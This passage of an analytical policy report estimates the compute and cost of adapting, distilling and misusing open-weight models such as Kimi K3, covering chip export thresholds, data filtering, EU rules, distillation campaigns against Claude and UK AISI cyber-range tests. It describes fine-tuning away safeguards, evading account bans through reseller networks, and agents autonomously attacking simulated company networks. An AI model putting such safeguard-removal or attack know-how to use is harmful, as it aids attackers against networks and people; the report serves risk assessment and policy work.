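Using more compute may still produce larger gains. Epoch AI found that the compute developers used for reasoning training had grown tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Growth that fast could not last long. If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pre-training compute, one more tenfold increase makes the two equal, and the developer's total supply of chips then limits further growth. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how close the newest models are to that point.

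The table shows how long different kinds of training would take on 750 H100s, about as many as the rental threshold allows. It assumes a K3-sized model originally trained on 20 trillion tokens, and chips running at 40 per cent of top speed.

| Training | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6.2 × 10^19 | 3.5 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning on 3.2 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.5 hours |
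| Reinforcement learning with 10% of the original compute | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning with 20% of the original compute | 2.5 × 10^24 | 14 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning with as much as the original compute | 1.2 × 10^25 | 16 months |

The time estimates for reinforcement learning are optimistic, because generating text is so inefficient. A run that used the same share of the original training compute as R1-Zero's would take a few months, perhaps much longer. A run that used as much compute as the original training would take well over a year, and better open models would probably have appeared by then. Controls therefore still somewhat constrain companies that want to improve a published model through extensive reinforcement learning.

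Such a company might try to spread the work over several data centres. Reinforcement learning suits this better than pre-training, because separate sites can generate attempts while exchanging data only occasionally. But the November 2026 rule would count the linked sites together.

Someone who is not subject to the threshold is limited by money. Reinforcement learning with a tenth of the original compute would take about 870,000 H100-hours and cost at least $2.6 million.

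### Leaving dangerous material out of training

As Gomes and many others point out, fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that developers have trained into open weights, and it takes little compute. Developers can make this less useful by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has little harmful knowledge even without its safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some without documents on the sensitive topics. Each training run took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, or 15,600 H100-hours. The filtering process that used the most compute added less than 1 per cent to that total.

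The strongest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. In a test that hid the answer options, the model's score fell from 36 to 24 per cent, about what it would get by guessing. Its score on a standard test of general knowledge fell only from 45 to 43 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge with the fine-tuning described earlier, which used 305 million tokens on two H200s. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout and withstood more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards.

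But the attack was very small, using about 1/2,500 of the compute of the original training and costing about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune could continue for thousands more steps at little extra cost. They think finding good data may be harder. They used an existing collection of more than 24,000 biology papers, whose creators spent over $200,000 on it and the related tests. Genuinely dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

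Filtering may therefore increase an attacker's need for data and expertise more than the need for chips. If nothing cheaper worked, an attacker could train an unfiltered model from scratch, which would cost about $47,000 for O'Brien and colleagues' small model and roughly $26 million for a K3-sized model. Restoring the knowledge must cost somewhere between a short fine-tuning run and a new model, and this range is too wide to say whether chip controls would matter.

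Rathi and Radford studied how data filtering works at different scales by training models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For some models they removed whole medical documents from the training data, and for others only the medical tokens within documents. Removing tokens worked much better. At the largest size, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30.

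The 7,000 figure measures how much less the model learned about medicine from the same amount of training. It does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much compute, because an attacker would fine-tune directly on medical text. When Rathi and Radford did this, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up. A model like K3, which has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as their largest, might need an even smaller share, though that is too far to extrapolate with confidence.

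Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Even after thorough filtering, a model can still use documents that a user gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included the relevant passage. Developers also have to filter before training, so the method cannot make already-public models safer.

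### The European Union's one-third line

The European Union's AI Act also uses compute thresholds, but to decide who has legal duties rather than who can get chips. Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have to document them, follow copyright law and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who fine-tunes a published model could in principle count as the provider of a new one.

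The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), fine-tuners become providers only if they use more than one third of the original model's training compute. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that fine-tuners who don't know that figure and can't estimate it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for models with "systemic risk" and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, which K3 would exceed if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens.

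A third of 10^25 is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 50,000 times the 6.2 × 10^19 FLOP in the fine-tuning example. Someone would have to fine-tune K3 on more than 5 trillion tokens to reach it. Even the lower threshold, for models without systemic risk, is over 500 times the compute in the example.

The Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most developers could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. For developers who exceed it, the duties normally cover only the modification. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who exceeds the threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

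Gomes objects that the most dangerous changes, those that remove safeguards, take so little compute that they will always fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would not help much, because it would also include almost every hobbyist and small business that adapts a model.

Large improvements in ability can also fall below the threshold. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used about a fifth of the original compute, so a company that achieved a similar gain this way with someone else's model would not normally count as the new model's provider.

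## How much compute it takes to distill a published model

A fine-tuned K3 still needs about a million dollars' worth of chips to run, but distillation can move part of K3's ability into a model small enough for a single graphics card.

Distillation starts with prompts, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks or ordinary questions. The teacher answers them, usually with its reasoning written out. The distiller then filters the answers. A program can check numbers or run code, and another model can grade the rest. Finally, the student trains on the remaining text as it would on any other. The student is usually an existing model that already handles language, so it mainly learns how the teacher works through problems.

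Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that "distillation" once referred only to training a student model on the probabilities that the teacher model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the single token it outputs. Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute them, whereas companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only text.

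### The cost of a billion tokens

The distiller pays once for the teacher to write the text and once for the student to learn from it:

distillation FLOP ≈ 2 × teacher's active parameters × tokens + 6 × student's active parameters × tokens

Suppose K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, generates one billion tokens to train a student model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes about 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 1.8 × 10^20. The total is about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 270 H100-hours at 40 per cent of top speed, which costs roughly $800. The largest published estimate of training compute for any model is Epoch AI's figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, which is more than a million times as much.

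In practice, generating the text costs far more than this, as it does in reinforcement learning. At Moonshot's price, a billion tokens from K3 would cost $15,000. If only one answer in four is good enough to keep, getting a billion usable tokens means generating four billion, at a cost of $60,000.

A small company can pay these sums. A Chinese company that rented as many H200s as the 12-million-TPP threshold allows could generate its billion tokens in less than two days, even at the slow speed the Hugging Face user measured.

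### Distillation from R1 to Claude

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, together with several smaller models distilled from it. Epoch AI estimates that the training data for distillation was 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so by the formula, generating this data took about 200 H100-hours. DeepSeek used the same data to train all the distilled models.

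The table lists the training compute and test scores for four of the students, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The hours assume one pass through the data at 40 per cent of top speed, so two or three passes would double or triple them. The figure for R1 covers its whole training and comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Model | H100-hours of training | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
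|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 2,800,000 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion student | 530 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion student | 230 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion student | 120 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion student | 25 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about ten points of R1 on all three tests with a tiny fraction of the compute. It has nearly as many active parameters as R1, so it saves little arithmetic per token, but it needs only 32 billion parameters in memory, compared with 671 billion for R1.

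The students' hours don't include the training Alibaba had already done. Alibaba reported pre-training Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which for a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as R1 took. Distillation took little compute here because the teacher and the student's base model had both already been through very large training runs, and the base model's weights were public.

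Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model much more cheaply in *s1*, also from January 2025. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's closed Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 H100-hours, which would cost around $20 at $3 an hour. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27 to 50 per cent, and higher still when they made it reason for longer. But the team had picked the 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for their quality, difficulty and variety, and the 7 hours don't include the work of building that pool.

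By 2026 some companies were collecting far more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and claims that the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't give chip-hours, but the exchange count allows a rough estimate. For an earlier campaign, Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure from Nathan Lambert. At that rate, Alibaba's exchanges would contain about 1.5 trillion tokens. Training a student with 30 billion active parameters on all of them would take 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 190,000 H100-hours, which is less than eleven days on 750 H100s. Alibaba probably discarded much of the text, which would reduce the compute needed.

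This total excludes the teacher's compute, because Claude generated its answers on chips that Anthropic and its cloud partners run. A company short of chips can get the more compute-intensive part of distillation done on someone else's chips for the price of the tokens, or for less if it uses stolen credit cards and API keys.

### Teachers that someone can cut off

Nobody can stop a person who has downloaded K3 from distilling it. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, sees every request, so it can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

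Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from February, accused three Chinese laboratories of getting round this through resellers with networks of fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts:

- MiniMax, over 13 million, mostly on programming and the use of tools
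- Moonshot AI, over 3.4 million, on programming, tool use, data analysis and computer vision
- DeepSeek, over 150,000, on reasoning and on grading answers, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning

Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence, using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It has not published the underlying records, and it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls, so its account needs some caution. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that OpenAI told a US House committee about similar conduct by DeepSeek employees.

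Closing accounts did little at first. According to Just Security, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours, and a single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day. In its September report, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven laboratories since February, and the largest was nine times the size of the three earlier campaigns combined.

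Some restrictions seem to have worked. Anthropic found no attempts to distill Claude Mythos 5, which is not open to the general public. Another Chinese laboratory, Zhipu, tried to collect answers on cybersecurity from Claude Fable 5, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model. Developers can also require proof of identity, or show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, which is less useful as training text. None of these measures can be applied to a teacher model whose weights are public. They also can't stop a laboratory from using text it has already collected, and if the student's weights are public, anyone can use the student as the next teacher.

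Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extraction at this scale requires advanced chips. The arithmetic only partly supports this. Training on the harvested text takes days on a cluster that a Chinese company may rent without crossing the threshold. The surrounding work takes more compute, including pre-training the student and running reinforcement learning on tasks that Claude helped write or grade. Chip controls slow that work whether or not the company distills.

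### The claim that K3 came from Claude Fable 5

On 22 July 2026, five days before Moonshot published K3's weights, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He added that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling US models. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports that he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and accessed them through Thailand, possibly to train its models.

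Researchers quickly objected that Kratsios had given no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Some also argued that training on a model's output is not theft, since nobody holds copyright in that output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have set a world record by training a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Moonshot denied in July that K3 was the product of distillation (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

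Xian's reply shows that Moonshot cannot have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but it does not rule out a late round of fine-tuning on them. A million exchanges of 10,000 tokens come to 10 billion tokens, and training a K3-sized model on them takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or less than six hours on 750 H100s. Collecting the exchanges could also be quick, since Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million a day. Moonshot would also have needed time for preparation and testing, so two weeks would have been tight but possible.

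Some outside evidence suggests that Claude's answers were in K3's training data. Soon after Moonshot AI launched the model, users shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis that found K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. A model can pick up this habit from Claude transcripts on the open web, so the evidence does not prove a deliberate distillation campaign. It also does not show whether the answers came from Fable or from older Claude models.

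Anthropic's September report strengthens the general accusation but does not confirm the specific one. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot. It also claims that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and saved answers for training. In the ten-day sample Anthropic describes, the great majority of these requests went to Opus, the class of models below Fable. The report does not mention K3, and the only attempts on Fable it describes are Zhipu's.

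OpenAI's evidence does not settle the matter either. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, dates the first attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning to early July. Tom's Hardware reports that, according to OpenAI, people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. It also reports that there were few attempts until 24 and 25 July, after K3 had launched, and that the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

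Together, this evidence suggests that Moonshot probably trained on a good deal of Claude's output. No one has proven that any of it came from Fable 5, and the government has not published whatever information it had.

### How far a student can follow its teacher

The R1 students' scores drop as the models get smaller, more on some benchmarks than on others. From the teacher to the smallest student, the MATH score falls by 13 points and the AIME score by 51. The apparent compute savings also vary by benchmark. Epoch AI calculates that distillation was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, and it warns against judging by any one benchmark. Distillers can choose prompts that resemble a well-known test, and their students may then score well on it without being much better at anything else.

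Broader comparisons are less dramatic. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the originals. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A 30-billion-parameter student of K3 would be about a hundred times smaller than K3, measured by total parameters.

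More worryingly, Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the harvested text contains little about either, because better reasoning is useful in every subject. Anthropic has not published the data, so it is hard to say how large the effect is. The finding is still compatible with the mini models' weakness, because a student can learn a general method from examples about mathematics but can learn a rare fact only from text that contains it. Much of what the student can reason about therefore depends on its own pre-training.

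A student model that only imitates its teacher is unlikely to overtake it, but filtering the teacher's outputs can raise the student above the teacher's average. If the teacher solves a hard problem once in ten attempts and the filter keeps only that attempt, the student trains only on successful attempts. This works where a program can check the answer, and it is a simple form of reinforcement learning. A strong student also brings abilities of its own. K3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, including some in programming, so if Moonshot's Claude data did come mainly from Opus models, K3 surpassed at least one of its likely teachers there.

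K3 still trailed the best closed models at its launch, as one would expect. A laboratory cannot distill a competitor's model until it has access to that model, and by the time it finishes training, the competitor has made further progress. Epoch AI concludes that a laboratory can pass the frontier only through its own innovations, although distillation may make that easier by bringing it close. It also cites Lambert's view that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which copying answers cannot replace.

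Epoch AI looked at how much distillation contributes to the progress of laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet the capability gap between Chinese and American models did not grow much. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a laboratory get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. For narrow abilities, the reduction can be much larger.

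Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this guess is thin. One of its better examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so the sixfold reduction is an upper bound on its effect. Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if copying were enough. But Epoch AI was writing in April, when the largest known distillation campaign had gathered perhaps 100 billion tokens. Alibaba's was more than ten times that size, and no one has published an estimate of how much it helped.

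Chip controls barely affect the distiller, who needs a few hundred to a few hundred thousand H100-hours and can often get the base model free. They can affect the training of the teacher, which takes thousands or millions of times as much compute. Distillation doesn't produce a better teacher, so someone still has to train one, but that company may be outside the controls. OpenAI published gpt-oss without needing a licence for its chips, and any developer in an unrestricted country could do the same with a stronger model. Export controls can delay the next public teacher only if they restrict the developer that would have published it.

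## Which harmful uses need only a few chips

Someone who wants to do harm can download the same public weights and rent the same chips as everyone else. The compute they need depends on how many tokens the model processes for each attempt, how many attempts each target takes, and how many targets there are.

The table compares four harmful uses of a model with 104 billion active parameters, the same number as Kimi K3, running on H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed. The token counts in the first and last rows are invented for illustration.

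| Use | Tokens | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one person, 200 long answers | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 short social media posts | 10 million | 2 × 10^18 | 1.5 |
| One attempt to take over a company network | 100 million | 2 × 10^19 | 15 |
| Ten attempts on each of 10,000 networks | 10 trillion | 2 × 10^24 | 1.5 million |

A single H100 could do the computation for any of the first three uses in less than a day, but the last would occupy 750 H100s for nearly three months. Reaching more targets doesn't necessarily take more compute. Generating 100,000 posts, which can reach many people, takes a tenth of the compute of one attack on a network.

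### Advice to one person

Suppose someone asks a model 200 questions about making a weapon, and it writes 5,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning. At Moonshot's price for K3, those million tokens would cost $15. The small Gemma model that produced 85 tokens a second on a gaming card could write the same number in a little over three hours, though its answers would be worse.

How dangerous a model's advice is depends on what the model knows and whether it will answer, and has little to do with the length of the advice. Anyone who holds the weights can train away the model's refusals. Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that someone who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen might cause a catastrophe with very little compute. A compute limit strict enough to prevent 200 long answers would also prevent almost every ordinary use of AI.

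### One long attack on a network

An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can issue commands, read the results and decide what to do next. It uses far more tokens than a conversation does.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well agents carry out cyberattacks. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the budget as 100 million tokens per attempt. For a K3-sized model, that comes to:

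2 × 104 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP

This is a third of the compute in the earlier fine-tuning example, which used the same number of tokens. It takes about 15 H100-hours and costs around $45 at $3 an hour.

The calculation probably overstates how much computation a run needs. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. These prices are all less than a dollar per million tokens, which is far too low if the models generated most of those tokens. Presumably most are earlier commands and results that the program sends back to the model at every step. An operator can store the model's intermediate results for this repeated text instead of recomputing them, and hosts charge much less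 for text handled this way.

Even so, someone who runs K3 privately will need many more than 15 chip-hours, because memory limits the machine more than arithmetic does. The 16 H200s in the Hugging Face user's test wrote 16.8 tokens a second. If 5 million of the 100 million tokens were newly written, generating them at that speed would take about three and a half days and cost $4,000.

Running several attempts in parallel would be more efficient, but only a few would fit, because an agent's record of its own work can easily fill a large part of the 309,000 tokens this machine had room for.

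Attackers may also need many attempts. If each one has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker needs ten on average and 22 for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Running 22 attempts one after another on the small private machine would cost up to $88,000, although the arithmetic alone would take about 320 H100-hours and cost less than $1,000.

Giving each attempt more tokens also raises the success rate, but with diminishing returns. In separate tests, AISI found that success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If K3 gained five points per doubling, raising its success rate from 10 to 30 per cent would take four doublings, or 1.6 billion tokens per attempt. That is about 230 H100-hours, or less than a day on 16 chips running efficiently.

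### Which models have completed the range

Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, was the first to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also closed, succeeded in 2 of 10.

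K3 seems to be the first open-weight model to complete the range. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July 2026, just before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts within the 100-million-token limit. K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model for cyberattacks, reached step 11. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps, and two of them completed the range, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 7.

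TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an average of 17 steps does not mean that K3 usually got about halfway. One success in ten attempts is also very little data. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to more than 40 per cent, so the 22 attempts calculated above could be far too many or far too few.

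UK AISI and CAISI separately tested K3 on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious outcome of exploiting one is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. An attacker who needs this skill gains little by renting more chips for K3.

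The evaluators had to switch off the US models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, but K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more use out of K3 than out of a stronger closed model that refuses the work or gets the account reported.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it and gives it initial access. They limit the claim to such networks. The test range has a deliberately built attack path, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, an alarm during the first attempt might prevent the other 21 attempts.

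AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that these two closed OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The harder network could be completed within the token budget allowed for The Last Ones, which suggests that the newer models succeeded mainly because they were better at the work. If a future open model with K3's dimensions were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would need about 11 H100-hours to process 73.1 million tokens.

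These runs were easier because a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, one of Windows' main protections was off, and no person or AI system responded to the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He expects open models of similar ability during 2027.

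### Campaigns against many people

Puri, who works at the research organisation RAND, studied how much compute four other kinds of attack need. He used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and took the scale of each campaign from a real case or from reported use:

- **Spear-phishing:** 2,500 to 25,000 personalised emails to a company's staff, modelled on a 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti that cost the company over $46 million
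- **Disinformation:** 50,000 to 100,000 posts, modelled on a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum
- **Voice cloning:** a live phone conversation in which a program transcribes what the victim says, composes a reply and speaks it in someone else's voice, all within about two seconds
- **Sexual deepfakes:** about 100,000 fake nude images for use in extortion, modelled on the DeepNude app

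Puri ran text, image and speech models on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each task used. He then simulated each campaign many times, varying the number and length of the messages, the size of the model and the time available. To allow for work he had left out, such as researching victims or reasoning at length, he multiplied the upper estimates by ten.

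One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of the estimated range for each campaign. Neither chip is under US export control. Ten V100s would exceed the upper estimates for all four campaigns, and Puri estimates that such a cluster costs a few thousand dollars on eBay.

The standard inference formula supports his claim about the text campaigns. At the top of his ranges, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each from a 30-billion-parameter model take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 25 minutes on an H100, and the campaign has at least two weeks to produce them. Even if this estimate were a hundred times too low, one H100 could finish in less than two days. Voice cloning needs speed more than high total compute, because the victim is waiting for an answer.

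The simulation is much weaker evidence that the campaigns would work. Puri measured the cost of producing emails and posts without testing whether anyone believed them. His phishing scenario assumes the attacker already controls company email accounts, and gaining that control may well be the hardest part. The disinformation scenario leaves out the work of creating and maintaining thousands of social media accounts. Puri says the original Brexit campaign is thought to have influenced the vote, but the number of posts does not show how many votes they changed.

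Puri relies on other studies for evidence that small models are good enough. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised deepfake images only about 60 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. The evidence on phishing is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model. Puri argues that small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking, but the ranking does not show that they write equally good phishing emails. He accepts that nobody has fully proven that models this small can carry out the campaigns.

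If they can't yet, Puri expects that they soon will be able to, because capable models are getting smaller. He took over 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each one's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, he then found the 25th-percentile size of all the models above a given average score. For a score of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The year probably ended around May 2025, when Puri consulted many of his sources, although the preprint is dated January 2026.

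The trend is real, but the factor of ten is rough. A score of 35 per cent was not especially high when the best model on the leaderboard had 52, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models for the tests. His method also depends on what people upload, so if hundreds of users publish variants of one good small model, the typical size falls even though nobody has made an equally capable smaller model. A tenfold reduction on general benchmarks also may not carry over to a long attack on a network, which takes planning and persistence as well as knowledge.

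Governments might lower their compute thresholds. Puri argues that this would interfere with ordinary work, and compares the harmful campaigns he analyzes with five legitimate uses of AI. Training one advertising model takes 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, more than the largest disinformation campaign in his ranges. Two of the five uses seem to need less compute than the disinformation campaign, though he claims that all five need more than any harmful campaign. By his own estimates, a day of screening email for a 1,000-person company takes at most 10^15 FLOP, and a day of transcribing calls takes less. The disinformation campaign takes at least 10^16 FLOP by the standard formula, before he widens the range. His conclusion still holds, because a limit that stopped the campaign would also stop the advertising model and much academic research.

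Puri accepts that controls can limit harms that grow with compute, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, which usually need the resources of a state or a large company. Controls can also limit attacks on thousands of separate networks. A criminal group with 16 H200s could attack a few networks at a time, but it would need far more chips to attack 10,000 at once.

### Attackers who have enough chips

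Enough compute does not guarantee a successful attack, and the additional danger from a public model may be small if attackers already have other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this additional danger the "marginal risk" and set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have.
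2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models or older technology.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that most of the studies had not shown how much risk open models added, but they did not conclude that the models were safe.

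Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, and many of these models run on an iPhone or MacBook. Kapoor and colleagues thought preventing the spread of such models was generally not feasible, and favoured action against the images and against models made specifically to produce them.

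The judgement on cybersecurity dates from February 2024, long before an open model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. It also covered only the search for flaws, whereas K3 carried out a whole simulated attack. The paper's framework is still useful for K3. The closed models are better at attacking networks, so K3's marginal risk comes mainly from people whom a closed model's safeguards or developer would stop. The size of that risk depends on how many such people there are and how well they could attack networks without AI, neither of which UK AISI and CAISI's test measured.

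For biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies in which a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet. They add that information may not be the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and might be easier to stop while acquiring these.

A randomised trial reported in February 2026 tested the skill part directly by giving 153 novices a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the series, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

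The result is evidence against the fear that AI could already guide almost anyone through difficult laboratory work. But with so few successes, the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. It used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial of 2026 models appears to be public. It also provides little evidence about people with some laboratory training, who might benefit more because they can follow advice that a novice cannot.

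These obstacles are a good reason to doubt that every owner of a graphics card is now a serious threat. They do not help the case for compute controls, because a shortage of chips does not hold these attackers back. A month on a supercomputer would not have improved the laboratory technique of the novices in the trial. An attacker without stolen passwords or a way into a network is in a similar position.

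If chip controls made computing time ten times as expensive, the computing for the 200 answers about weapons would cost about $4.40 instead of 44 cents, and the computing for one attempt on AISI's range would cost about $450 instead of $45. The cost of the private run with the slow 16-chip machine would rise to $40,000, which might deter a poor attacker but not a profitable ransomware gang. The higher price would seldom change the outcome, because people who lacked the necessary skill or materials would fail anyway and the others could usually still pay.

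The obstacles may also weaken as models get better at guiding people through practical work or breaking into networks on their own. Puri suggests identifying and guarding the raw materials and datasets that particular attacks depend on, though he warns that the right ones are hard to identify. Where a government can do this, the protection works however many chips an attacker has.

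## Whether chip scarcity limits large-scale deployment

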